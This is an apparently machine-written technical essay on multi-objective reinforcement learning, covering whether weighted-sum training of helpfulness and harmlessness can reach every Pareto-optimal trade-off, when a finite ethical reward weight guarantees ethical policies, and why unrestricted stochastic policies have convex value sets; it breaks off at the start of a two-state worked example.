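# Whether language-model policies have convex value sets, and what weighted-sum training misses if they do not

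## Policies, value vectors and weighted sums

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by giving its behaviour a numerical score and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many tasks have several scores. A chatbot, for example, should be both helpful and harmless, and a response that does well on one count can do badly on the other. The common remedy is to give each score a fixed weight and train on the weighted sum. Whether this can reach every worthwhile compromise depends mainly on whether the set of achievable score combinations is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

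### Decision processes with several rewards

The Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) covers the version with several objectives, which differs only in that the reward is a vector with one number per objective.

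A policy assigns a probability to every action in every state. A deterministic policy puts probability 1 on a single action in each state, while a stochastic policy may spread the probability over several. A tabular policy stores the probabilities for each state separately in a table, so changing them for one state doesn't affect the others. A parameterized policy computes them from a formula with a fixed number of adjustable parameters, usually a neural network, so changing one parameter can affect behaviour in many states. Tables are easier to reason about, but realistic state spaces are often infinite or too large to enumerate, as Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, so practitioners have to use function approximators such as neural networks.

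The value vector of a policy is its expected total reward on each objective, V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], where r₁, r₂, … are the reward vectors of successive steps and E is the average over many runs. With one objective, any two policies can be compared by a single number. With several, policy A may be better on helpfulness and policy B on harmlessness, so neither ranks above the other. A policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of achievable value vectors that no other achievable vector dominates. From a point on the frontier, improving one objective always makes another worse.

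Linear scalarization turns the value vector into a single number by multiplying each component by a fixed weight and adding the results. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine. If the value vector lists the expected kilos of each mineral and the weights are the market prices per kilo, the weighted sum is the mine's expected revenue. Because a weighted sum of totals equals the total of the weighted sums, an engineer can apply the weights to each step's reward and then use any ordinary single-reward algorithm. By a classical theorem, single-reward problems always have at least one optimal policy that is deterministic, so maximizing a fixed weighted sum never requires randomness.

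### Text generation as a decision process

Language models fit this scheme closely, and Han and Hu (2026) give the full mapping in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. The state is the prompt together with the tokens (words or pieces of words) generated so far, and the action is the next token. The transition is deterministic because the new token is added to the end of the text. Generation stops at a special end-of-sequence token, where a reward function scores the finished response. All earlier steps earn zero reward. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it. Responses have finite length, so no discounting is needed and γ is 1.

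A language model's output layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model is therefore already a policy, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, and training only has to adjust its parameters. The policy is stochastic if it samples from those probabilities and deterministic if it always picks the most probable token.

Because the state holds the entire text so far, such a policy can depend on everything since the prompt, but the number of states is enormous. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives typical vocabulary sizes of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. With 32,000 tokens, a single prompt has about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token continuations (32,000 to the tenth power), and a tabular policy would need a row for each. No computer can hold such a table, so language-model policies are parameterized, with vastly fewer parameters than states.

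In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model, a network that scores responses, to those comparisons. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a multi-objective form with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Training maximizes the weighted sum w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × harmlessness, for some chosen w between 0 and 1, minus a KL penalty. The penalty, scaled by a coefficient β, grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model.

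A model's value vector consists of its two reward scores, each averaged over prompts and responses. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) write the training objective in terms of this vector. The KL penalty is not a component of the vector, but it affects which vector training produces. Zhou and colleagues repeat the training at different values of w to offer users a range of trade-offs. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) does the same with a seven-billion-parameter model, but each of its objectives is the score of the best of four sampled responses. Instead of a weighted sum, *Safe RLHF* (2023) uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes the Safe RLHF objective as maximizing helpfulness under a constraint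 that limits harmful responses.

### A good policy that no weight selects

In an invented example, a chatbot has three possible policies, each with a value vector (helpfulness, harmlessness). The full-answer policy responds completely to everything and has value (1, 0). The refusal policy declines everything and has value (0, 1). The compromise policy answers with some caution and has value (0.4, 0.4). None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto frontier, and a developer could reasonably prefer the compromise.

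A weighted sum with weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness gives full answers a score of w, refusals 1 − w, and the compromise 0.4w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the compromise scores below the better of the other two at every weight, by 0.1 when the weights are equal and by more otherwise.

Roijers and colleagues adapt a similar case from a 1982 paper by White, with a single state and three actions with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The balanced action scores 1 per step at any weights, while the better of the other two scores at least 1.5. In their mining example, the owner prefers a site with some of both minerals because it serves clients with different interests, but the site holds too little in total to be the most valuable at any pair of prices.

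The general argument is short. Draw the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Its midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), beats the compromise on both objectives, so it has the higher weighted score under any weights. But the midpoint's score is the average of the scores at the two ends, and an average cannot exceed the larger of the numbers that go into it. At least one end must therefore beat the compromise. The same reasoning applies to any point that lies below a segment between two achievable points, and *The Operable Pareto Front* (2026) states it as a proposition about the convex hull, which is the smallest convex set containing the given points. (Multi-objective papers often use "convex hull" for something else, namely the policies that are optimal under some positive weights. Roijers and colleagues flag the difference in a footnote.)

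A stretch of the Pareto frontier that lies below such a segment is called concave because it looks like a dent from outside the set. Trying more weights does not help find the solutions there. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested a weighted-sum learner with 11 weight settings on a version of Deep Sea Treasure whose frontier has a concave part. This benchmark trades the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. The learner struggled to find the solutions in the concave part, whereas Pareto Q-learning, which keeps whole vectors instead of summing them, found most of the frontier. The frontier's shape may not explain the whole difference, since the weighted-sum learner also tended to lose solutions it had already found.

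If all weights are positive, the policy with the highest weighted sum is on the Pareto frontier, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. Lee and colleagues add that when a weight is zero, it may still be possible to improve the winner on the ignored objective without losing value on the others. Linear scalarization fails by missing some Pareto-optimal policies, which all lie on the upper-right part of the boundary. The lower and left-hand sides of the set don't matter because weights are never negative, so maximizing always favors points up and to the right.

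Suppose the achievable vectors are (0, 0) and every point on the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). This set is not convex because it lacks (0.5, 0), the midpoint of (0, 0) and (1, 0). Yet every point on its frontier is optimal at equal weights. Because these points tie, the weights alone do not determine which one training returns. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) also distinguishes cases by the shape of the frontier. Varying the weights recovers every point of a frontier that bulges outward, but only the extreme solutions at the ends of one that is concave throughout.

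### Three value sets and two questions

Whether the compromise is a good point depends on which other policies are available. In a response-level mixture, a coin flip before each response decides whether the full-answer policy or the refusal policy writes all of it. The mixture's value vector is (0.5, 0.5), which dominates the compromise. If the mixture is available, the compromise is therefore no longer on the frontier, and the weighted sum no longer misses anything.

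That conclusion holds for averages, which are all that a value vector describes. Each individual user still gets either a full answer or a refusal. Hayes and colleagues distinguish problems where utility comes from the average over many runs from problems where it comes from single outcomes. Their example of the second kind is medicine, where patients would probably object to a random choice of drugs.

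The set of value vectors available to a language model can be defined in three ways. The ideal value set contains the value vectors of all stochastic policies, whether or not a network can represent them. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) prove in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that this set is convex for finite processes with discounting. The representable value set contains the value vectors of the policies that a given network can express with some setting of its parameters. The trained value set contains those that a given training procedure reaches from its starting point. The trained set lies inside the representable set because a trained network is one setting of the parameters, and the representable set lies inside the ideal set because every setting gives a stochastic policy.

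A set in this chain can be convex even if a smaller set inside it is not. The triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) is convex and contains all three value vectors of the chatbot example, but those three points alone have a dent. A smaller set can also have a worse frontier than the larger set around it, so a model may be on the frontier of what its training reaches and still be well short of what the network could do.

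Papers on alignment often don't make these distinctions. Zhou and colleagues separate the "empirical front" of their trained models from the Pareto front it approximates, but the gap between the two combines limits of the network with limits of the training. Lee and colleagues train one model to follow whatever weights the prompt states ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful"). They note that the usual averaged objective promotes coverage of the frontier in ideal settings if the model has "sufficient representation capability", which is an assumption about the representable set. *Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment* reports two failures on helpfulness against harmlessness. In the "Optimization Gap", conflicting gradients make the model's behaviour uneven across preferences. In the "Geometric Gap", a weighted sum cannot reach the non-convex parts of the frontier.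 If the ideal set is convex for text generation too, those parts must come from the network or its training.

Work on ethical Markov decision processes adds an ethical reward, multiplied by an ethical weight, to an agent's individual reward and shows that every optimal policy is ethical if that weight is large enough. Does that guarantee still hold when the policy is a finite-capacity network that gradient training has to find? A separate question is whether linear scalarization of helpfulness and harmlessness misses trade-offs that the model could otherwise offer. A large ethical weight can favor an ethical policy even when the weighted sum misses a trade-off. In the chatbot example, suppose harmlessness is the ethical reward and helpfulness has a weight of 1. The refusal policy, the only fully harmless one of the three, has the highest weighted sum at every ethical weight above 1 despite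 the dent in the value set, but the compromise policy doesn't have the highest sum at any ethical weight.

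## What the ethical-weight theorem proves and what it assumes

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, asked when a threshold like the one in the chatbot example exists in other decision processes and how to compute it. One of their motivating cases is a robot that has to buy an object and should never steal it, however much time or money that would save, so a weight that only makes theft rarer isn't enough. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, kept the result and added a method for turning moral norms into rewards.

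### The ethical embedding problem

The agent has an individual reward R₀ for its original task and an ethical reward with two parts. The normative part, R_N, is zero or negative and penalizes breaches of norms. The evaluative part, R_E, is zero or positive and rewards praiseworthy actions. In the 2022 version, a moral value consists of norms that forbid, permit or require actions, and a function that rates actions from −1 (strongly against the value) to 1 (strongly in its favor). The agent receives −1 each time it performs a forbidden action or omits a required one. A praiseworthy action gives a reward equal to its rating. A blameworthy but permitted action gives 0, so that the evaluative part does not restrict the agent further than the norms do.

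Adding up each reward over time gives a value vector with two components, the individual value V₀ and the ethical value E = V_N + V_E. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) notes that machine-ethics researchers often model a moral dimension as an extra objective in this way. An ethical policy never breaks a norm and collects as much evaluative reward as any policy can. An ethical-optimal policy has the highest individual value among the ethical policies. There may be several ethical-optimal policies, but they all have the same value vector, (V₀*, E*).

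The ethical embedding problem is to find an ethical weight w such that every policy that maximizes V₀ + wE is ethical-optimal. This must hold for every maximizing policy because a learner may return any of them. The goal is to find the smallest such weight, to interfere as little as possible with the agent's learning.

Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute the policies that are optimal for some positive ethical weight, together with their value vectors. This is the "convex hull" in the multi-objective sense. The authors adapt an existing method, Convex Hull Value Iteration, to search only the weights they need.
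2. Sort these vectors by ethical value and take the top two. The first is the ethical-optimal vector (V₀*, E*), and the second is the "second-best" vector (V₀′, E′).
3. Solve V₀* + wE* > V₀′ + wE′ for w. If the process can start in several states, the inequality has to hold in each of them.

The result is an ordinary decision process with the single reward R₀ + w(R_N + R_E).

### The Public Civility Game

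Both papers illustrate the algorithm with a small grid world. Two agents walk to their destinations, and garbage blocks the left agent, which is the one that learns. It can push the garbage aside, which may hit the other agent, or take it to a bin, which is safe but slower. The right agent follows a fixed rule, except that it has a 50% chance of standing still in the first step. The learning agent receives a reward of 20 for reaching its goal and −1 in every other step. In the 2022 version, the ethical reward is −1 for hitting the other agent and 1 for using the bin.

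Three policies are optimal for some ethical weight.

| Policy | Individual value | Ethical value | Ethical weights at which it is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −0.50 | 0 to about 5.2 |
| Regimented | 1.43 | 0.12 | about 5.2 to 7 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The Unethical policy throws the garbage away regardless of who is there. The Regimented policy obeys the norm against hitting the other agent but doesn't always use the bin. The Ethical policy always uses the bin. Unethical and Regimented tie when 4.67 − 0.5w = 1.43 + 0.12w, which gives w = 3.24/0.62, or about 5.23. Regimented and Ethical tie when 1.43 + 0.12w = 0.59 + 0.24w, which gives w = 0.84/0.12 = 7. At exactly 7, both score 2.27, so the weight has to be larger for Ethical to score highest, and the paper uses 7.1.

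The threshold of 7 is the individual reward lost by arriving one step late. With the paper's discount factor of 0.7, the values in the table fit a game in which the Unethical policy arrives in the fourth step (−1 − 0.7 − 0.49 + 20 × 0.343 = 4.67), the Ethical policy in the sixth, and the Regimented policy in the fifth or the sixth with equal probability. On this reading, the Ethical policy differs from the Regimented one only in the runs where the latter arrives in the fifth step. At that step, arriving immediately is worth 20. Using the bin instead gives a reward of −1 and postpones the 20 by a step, which is worth −1 + 0.7 × 20 = 13. The delay therefore loses 7 units of individual reward and earns 1 unit of ethical reward. The threshold would be the same if the norm concerned something far more serious than litter.

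The ethical weight needed also depends on the units of reward. In the 2021 paper, the ethical rewards are 10 and −10, and the optimal policy changes at weights of 0.52 and 0.7. For its learning experiment, the 2022 paper lists a weight of 0.71 and a learned ethical value of 2.4, which match the older rewards and were apparently carried over. With the 2022 rewards, a weight of 0.71 would select the Unethical policy, which scores about 4.3 against 0.8 for the Ethical one. On the older scale, the experiment matched the theory's prediction. The agent used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state, and its values settled at those of the Ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

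### Why a finite weight exists

The 2021 proof by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compares deterministic policies as the ethical weight rises. An unethical policy has an ethical value below E*, so raising the weight adds less to its score than to an ethical policy's. Every unethical policy, even one that is optimal at the current weight, therefore has a finite threshold above which an ethical policy scores higher. A finite process has finitely many deterministic policies, so one of these thresholds is the largest, and above it no unethical policy is optimal. The remaining policies all have ethical value E*, so the optimal ones are those with the highest individual value, which are the ethical-optimal policies.

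The proof assumes that an ethical policy exists. This condition is stated explicitly and compared to the principle that "ought implies can". Without it, a large ethical weight can select a policy that breaks a norm. In an invented example, policy A breaks one norm (−1) and earns 3 units of praise, while policy B breaks none and earns 1. Neither policy is ethical, because A violates a norm and B earns less praise than is possible. The ethical totals are 2 for A and 1 for B, so a large ethical weight selects A. The 2021 paper presents the split into normative and evaluative rewards as a way to prevent an agent from accumulating praise while disregarding norms. But the algorithm first adds the two rewards together, so the protection comes from the assumption that one policy can maximize both at once. The 2022 paper also rules out norms that contradict each other, which excludes genuine moral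 dilemmas.

The proof needs a finite number of policies when it picks the largest overtaking weight, because an infinite set of weights may have no largest member. In a finite process, considering only deterministic policies loses nothing, because the value vector of a stochastic policy is a weighted average of those of deterministic policies, and the whole value set is a polygon. The 2022 proof differs slightly in using the intermediate value theorem to show that, for each unethical policy with a higher individual value, the difference in score from the ethical-optimal policy changes sign at some weight. It then selects the policy with the largest such weight. The intermediate value theorem gives a crossing for each policy separately, so this proof also needs a finite number of policies to guarantee a largest crossing.

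The assumption that the process is finite is easy to lose when the theorem is restated. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) applies the result to an agent that learns separate estimates of its ordinary and normative rewards and then combines them in a weighted sum. Its version of the theorem states only one condition, that "at least one ethical policy exists". That condition is enough in a finite process but not in general, as the quarter circle below shows.

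The last assumption, which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues state explicitly in 2022, is that the agent's learning algorithm can find the optimal policy. If it can, the agent will learn ethical behaviour. Q-learning with a table can find that policy given enough training, although the standard convergence theorem also requires a learning rate that shrinks over time, and the experiment kept it at 0.8. Close to the smallest weight, however, a small error can change the result. At the recommended weight of 7.1, the Ethical policy scores 2.294 and the Regimented policy 2.282, so a learner that comes within 0.02 of the best possible score may have learned the wrong policy. A larger weight widens the gap, but how much error a given weight tolerates needs a separate calculation. The theorem also covers only the policy at the end of training. Until then, the agent can try forbidden actions and learns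 from the penalties.

### The smallest weight as a ratio

The smallest sufficient weight has a short formula. The ethical-optimal policy beats a less ethical policy π when

V₀* + wE* > V₀(π) + wE(π).

Moving the individual values to one side and the ethical values to the other gives

w > (V₀(π) − V₀*) / (E* − E(π)).

The numerator is what the agent gains for itself by behaving less ethically, and the denominator is what it loses in ethical value. The ratio is the individual gain per unit of ethical loss. A weight that works has to beat this ratio for every less ethical policy, so the threshold is

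w* = sup { (V₀(π) − V₀*) / (E* − E(π)) : E(π) < E* },

where sup (supremum) is the smallest number that none of the ratios exceeds. If w* is negative, being less ethical never pays and any positive weight will do. In a workshop paper of 2023, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, print essentially this formula for finite processes, with a maximum over policies and states and a small positive number added to break ties.

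In the Public Civility Game, the Unethical policy gains 4.08 and loses 0.74 relative to the Ethical one, a ratio of about 5.5. The Regimented policy gains 0.84 and loses 0.12, a ratio of 7, which sets the threshold because it is the larger of the two.

The derivation doesn't use a midpoint between two policies, so it doesn't require the value set to be convex. The formula works unchanged in the chatbot example, where the value set has a dent. Relative to refusal, full answers gain 1 and lose 1, a ratio of 1, while the compromise gains 0.4 and loses 0.6, a ratio of 0.67. The threshold is still 1.

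Filling in the dent wouldn't change the threshold either, because a value set and its convex hull always have the same smallest ethical weight. A mixture's individual gain and ethical loss are the weighted averages of its members' gains and losses, so if no member gains more than w* per unit of ethical loss, neither can the mixture. For example, an equal mixture of the Unethical and Regimented policies has the value vector (3.05, −0.19) and a ratio of 2.46/0.43, or about 5.7, which lies between 5.5 and 7. The same averaging explains why a polygon has a finite threshold even though it contains infinitely many points, because the largest ratio at its finitely many corners bounds the ratio everywhere else.

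The theorem does not require a convex value set. The algorithm computes a convex hull so that it can compare two vectors instead of all of them. Along the hull, the ratio rises from one corner to the next toward the ethical-optimal point, so that point's nearest neighbour always has the highest ratio. The second most ethical policy overall can have a lower ratio. Suppose the civility game had a fourth policy with value (0.60, 0.23). It is more ethical than the Regimented policy, but its ratio is only 0.01/0.01 = 1. A designer who relied on that ratio and set the weight to 2 would get the Unethical policy, which scores 3.67 at that weight against 1.07 for the Ethical policy. The fourth policy lies below the segment between Regimented and Ethical, so it is not optimal at any weight and does not appear in the hull that the algorithm computes.

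### A convex set with no finite weight

What the theorem does require is a bounded ratio, and a convex value set can fail to have one. Take the quarter circle of all points (x, y) with x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x² + y² ≤ 1, where x is individual value and y is ethical value. It is convex. Its most ethical point is (0, 1), at the top, where the boundary is horizontal. A policy that moves away from the top along the arc by an angle a has the value vector (sin a, cos a), so it gains sin a and loses 1 − cos a. The ratio is

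sin a / (1 − cos a) = cot(a/2),

which grows without limit as a approaches zero. No finite weight exceeds all these ratios.

For any weight w, the best point is (1, w)/√(1 + w²). This is about (0.14, 0.99) at w = 7 and about (0.01, 0.99995) at w = 100. A larger weight makes the agent more ethical, but the agent always does better by being slightly unethical than by being fully ethical, because moving a small distance a from the top, (0, 1), produces a gain proportional to a and a loss proportional only to a².

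A decision process with a single state can have this frontier. The agent picks an angle a between 0 and 90 degrees and receives the rewards (sin a, cos a). Randomizing over angles fills in the area between the arc and its chord and leaves the arc as the frontier. An ethical policy exists (always choose zero), and the learner may be perfect, so the theorem's only unmet assumption is that the process is finite. If the agent can choose only whole degrees, the value set is a polygon again and the theorem holds, with a smallest weight of cot(0.5°), about 115. With tenths of a degree, the smallest weight is about 1,146. A finite process therefore always has a finite ethical weight, but a fine enough approximation to a curved frontier can make that weight arbitrarily large.

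The same shape can arise in ordinary trade-offs. Suppose that when a driver exceeds a safe speed by a small amount x, the time saved is proportional to x and the expected harm is proportional to x². The ratio of time saved to expected harm is then proportional to 1/x, so a little speeding is still optimal under any finite penalty. If the gain is x and the harm is x², the best choice when harm has weight w is x = 1/(2w).

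A finite ethical weight is enough for a curved frontier as long as the frontier isn't flat at its most ethical point. Suppose the designer of the quarter-circle process caps the ethical reward at 0.8, so that any angle with a cosine of at least 0.8 counts as fully ethical. The ethical-optimal point then has individual value 0.6 and ethical value 0.8, and the arc slopes there. Moving down the arc from that point gains at most 0.8/0.6 units of individual value per unit of ethical value lost, so an ethical weight of 4/3 is enough to keep the point optimal. However, the cap weakens the definition of "fully ethical".

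*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) is more sceptical. Using Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as an example, it says there is generally no straightforward way to write a single reward for strictly ranked objectives without sometimes encouraging the agent to put a lesser objective first. The theorem shows that a reward that avoids this exists for finite processes, but it is not straightforward to write, because w* depends on the transitions and rewards of the particular process, and the designer has to solve much of the process to find the weight. The lexicographic algorithms don't need a weight. They maximize the first of several reward functions, then maximize the second among the policies that do best on the first, and so on. The paper proves that these algorithms converge.

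### Several ranked values

A society usually has more than one moral value. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues extend the guarantee to several values, ranked by priority, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (*Artificial Intelligence*, volume 351, article 104460, 2026). The agent's own objective becomes one more value, "achievement", which may rank anywhere except first. An ethical policy is now one that does best on the highest-ranked value, then does best on the next value among the policies that tie, and so on down the ranking. The 2023 workshop paper sets out an earlier form of this method.

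The 2023 proof works by induction on the number of values. With two values, the ratio formula gives a weight for the more important one. With more, the proof finds weights for all the values except the highest, uses them to combine those values into a single reward, and then applies the two-value case to that reward and the highest value. It follows that for any ranking of the values, the best policy in a finite process is optimal for some set of positive weights, so a weighted sum can always reach it, even if the frontier is non-convex elsewhere.

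Weights built this way can become large, because each value has to outweigh everything below it. The paper therefore chooses all the weights together with a linear program, which minimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. Here the quantity is the weighted value of the ethical policy, and the constraints require that policy to beat every other policy on the hull by a small margin, with the weight on achievement fixed at 1. In the paper's example with one state, four actions and three values, the weights (10, 1, 100) select the right action, and so do the smaller weights (3, 1, 4).

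Equal weights would select the same action but change the order of the others. The second-best action would have a reward of 2 on the most important value, while an action with a reward of 8 on that value would come last. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) describes the agent in this framework as maximizing the reward for the highest value, then the second highest, and so on. That is accurate for the optimal policy, but an agent that falls short of the optimum is trying to maximize a weighted sum, and it may give up reward on a higher value before a lower one.

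Both papers use a self-driving car with three values as their main example: safety, comfort and achievement. In the 2023 version, the car receives 14 for reaching its destination, −1 in all other steps, and −10 for hitting a pedestrian or driving over a bumpy area. Pedestrians move partly at random. With safety ranked first and achievement last, the hull has 14 policies, and the ethical one scores 6 on achievement with no penalties. A policy that only pursues achievement scores 10 but receives penalties of 20 and 7.5 on the other two values. The 2026 paper uses its own car example to show that changing the order of the values changes what counts as ethical behaviour.

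In the paper's solution for the car, the weights are 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, assuming they follow the order in which the paper lists the rewards. Safety is the most important value but can have the smallest weight because a single policy avoids both safety and comfort penalties. The two values therefore don't conflict at the optimum, and each only has to outweigh achievement. The linear program also doesn't select for the smallest weights. The ethical policy has no penalties, so its weighted value is 6 whatever the weights on safety and comfort, and every set of weights that meets the constraints is an equally good solution.

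Finding the hull takes nearly all of the computing time. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured this time in WalkRoom, a synthetic grid world with one dimension per value, where every move along a dimension lowers the score on the corresponding value. They ran 64 configurations ten times each on a 12-core machine. For grids with seven cells per dimension, the average times to find the hull were as follows.

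| Values | States | Seconds to compute the hull |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 16,807 | 48.8 |
| 6 | 117,649 | 696 |
| 7 | 823,543 | 17,272 |

Each additional value multiplies the number of states by 7, but it multiplies the time by about 8, then 14, then 25. Sorting the policies and solving the linear program took less than a hundredth of a second on average in all four cases. Half of the 64 configurations finished within ten seconds, while 13 took more than ten hours, including almost all of those with more than seven values. These figures are for the 2023 implementation, and the 2026 article reports its own study of the computation required.

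In *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir consider organizations, such as a fire department, whose values may conflict without a fixed order of priority. They use an exact algorithm to compute the value vectors of all Pareto-optimal policies, then let the organization choose among them. The method needs no ethical weight, and the policies it finds include some that no weighted sum would select.

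All of these methods require going through the states of a finite process, which is infeasible for the number of texts a language model can produce. The group's 2021, 2022 and 2023 experiments use Q-learning on small grids, and the 2023 paper specifies the tabular form. If a neural network replaces the table, a sufficient weight for the full set of policies still exists if the process is finite, because its existence doesn't depend on the learner. Computing the weight is less certain, because an approximate hull may lack the policy that determines it. If the calculation missed the Regimented policy in the civility game, it would return a threshold of about 5.5. At a weight of 5.6, the Regimented policy scores 2.10 and the Ethical policy 1.93, so even a perfect learner would choose the Regimented policy and sometimes leave the garbage out of the bin. Gradient training also has no general guarantee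 of finding the optimum.

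## Why unrestricted stochastic policies give a convex value set

A large enough ethical weight works whether or not the value set is convex, but the shape of the frontier determines which points a weighted sum can reach. The ideal value set, which contains the value vectors of all stochastic policies, is convex. This means that for any two policies, every point on the segment between their value vectors is the value vector of some policy. The standard proof constructs that policy by averaging how often each of the two policies takes each action in each state. Averaging their action probabilities in each state usually gives a different point, because those probabilities also affect which states the agent reaches.

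### Averaging visit frequencies

For a given policy, let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, where an occurrence after t steps counts as γᵗ instead of 1. The table of these numbers is the policy's occupancy measure. Its entries add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), because the agent takes one action per step. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rescales the entries so they add up to 1, which does not affect the argument.

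The entries have to balance. The agent is in state s either because it started there or because its previous action led there, so for every state s

Σₐ x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′),

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after action a′ in state s′, and the second sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). The factor γ is there because the agent arrives one step after it acts. The entries also can't be negative. *How does Your RL Agent Explore?* (2024) gives these conditions under the name "Bellman Flow Constraint". They are linear in x, and they are the same for all policies.

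The value vector is also linear in x. If R(s, a) is the reward vector for action a in state s, then V = Σ x(s, a) R(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

The policy can be recovered from its occupancy measure by division: π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σₐ′ x(s, a′). This works for any table of non-negative numbers that satisfies the constraints, even one that did not come from a known policy. Define a policy by these ratios. The table's total for each state and the policy's actual visits to that state both solve the same balance equations. When γ is below 1, those equations have only one solution, because the difference between two solutions could be no larger than γ times itself and must therefore be zero. The table is thus the occupancy measure of the policy derived from it. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) takes this result from Puterman's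 textbook on Markov decision processes and adds that the policy is arbitrary in states the agent never reaches. (The description of the relationship as one-to-one in *How does Your RL Agent Explore?* is therefore strictly correct only if the agent can reach every state.)

It follows that the value set is convex. Let two policies have occupancy measures x₁ and x₂ and value vectors V₁ and V₂, and let 0 ≤ δ ≤ 1. The table (1 − δ)x₁ + δx₂ satisfies the constraints, since a weighted average of two solutions to the same linear equations is also a solution. Some policy therefore has this table as its occupancy measure, and because values are linear in x, its value vector is (1 − δ)V₁ + δV₂.

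Dividing as before gives the new policy explicitly. If u₁(s) and u₂(s) are the discounted numbers of visits to state s under the two policies, then

π(a | s) = [(1 − δ) u₁(s) π₁(a | s) + δ u₂(s) π₂(a | s)] / [(1 − δ) u₁(s) + δ u₂(s)].

In each state, the policy that goes there more often has more influence.

For example, suppose an agent can stay for a reward of (1, 0) or leave, ending the process, for a reward of (0, 1). Let γ be 0.5. Always staying is worth (2, 0) and makes two discounted visits to the state. Leaving immediately is worth (0, 1) and makes one visit. To get the midpoint, (1, 0.5), the agent has to stay with probability 2/3, because the staying policy contributes twice as many visits. Staying with probability 1/2 gives (0.67, 0.67), which is on the same segment but closer to the leaving policy.

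Finitely many linear equations and inequalities define the set of occupancy measures, so it is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. The value set is a linear image of that polytope, so it is a polytope too. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that deterministic policies achieve all of the value set's corners, assuming that the process can start in any state. They also show that neighbouring corners almost always belong to policies that differ in a single state. Their algorithm uses this to trace the whole frontier, solving one weighted-sum problem to find a first corner and then moving from corner to corner by changing one action at a time.

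### What Lu, Herman and Yu added

Lu and colleagues proved the convexity theorem for stationary policies, which use the same action probabilities every time the agent returns to a state. They say researchers had believed for more than a decade that the value sets of such policies were irregularly shaped, and they cite the surveys by Roijers and colleagues and by Hayes and colleagues, among other examples. They consider this belief the key reason people thought weighted sums could not find all Pareto-optimal policies.

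Their theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, and a process that runs forever. It covers the values from any single starting state and the average values for any fixed distribution over starting states. It also assumes that the policy's action probabilities in each state can vary independently of those in all other states, as they can when stored in a table.

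The result is closer to earlier work than the abstract suggests. The occupancy-measure proof above is essentially the one in the paper's appendix, which credits the convexity of occupancy measures to a 1983 book by Kallenberg. The paper also cites Feinberg and Shwartz, who proved convexity in 1995 for policies that may change over time, and Vamplew and colleagues, who found it for random mixtures of deterministic policies. The theorem shows that convexity requires neither time-varying policies nor random mixtures. If a coin toss at the start decides which of two policies to follow, a single stationary policy can achieve the same value without using the toss.

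Their main proof doesn't use occupancy measures. They first show that changing a policy in only one state moves its value vector along a straight line, as in the example of staying or leaving. Then they show that if a policy is not optimal for any weights, including negative ones, small changes in several states together can move its value vector in any direction. Gradually changing one such policy can therefore move its value vector in a straight line to that of another. They treat policies on the boundary of the set as limits.

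### A worked example with two states

Lu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a process that has two states, s₀ and s₁, two actions, a₀ and a₁, and a discount factor of 0.5. After any action, the next state is equally likely to be s₀ or s₁. In s₀, action a₀ gives the reward vector (1, 5) and a₁ gives (5, 1). In s₁, a₀ gives (10, 1) and a₁ gives (5, 2).

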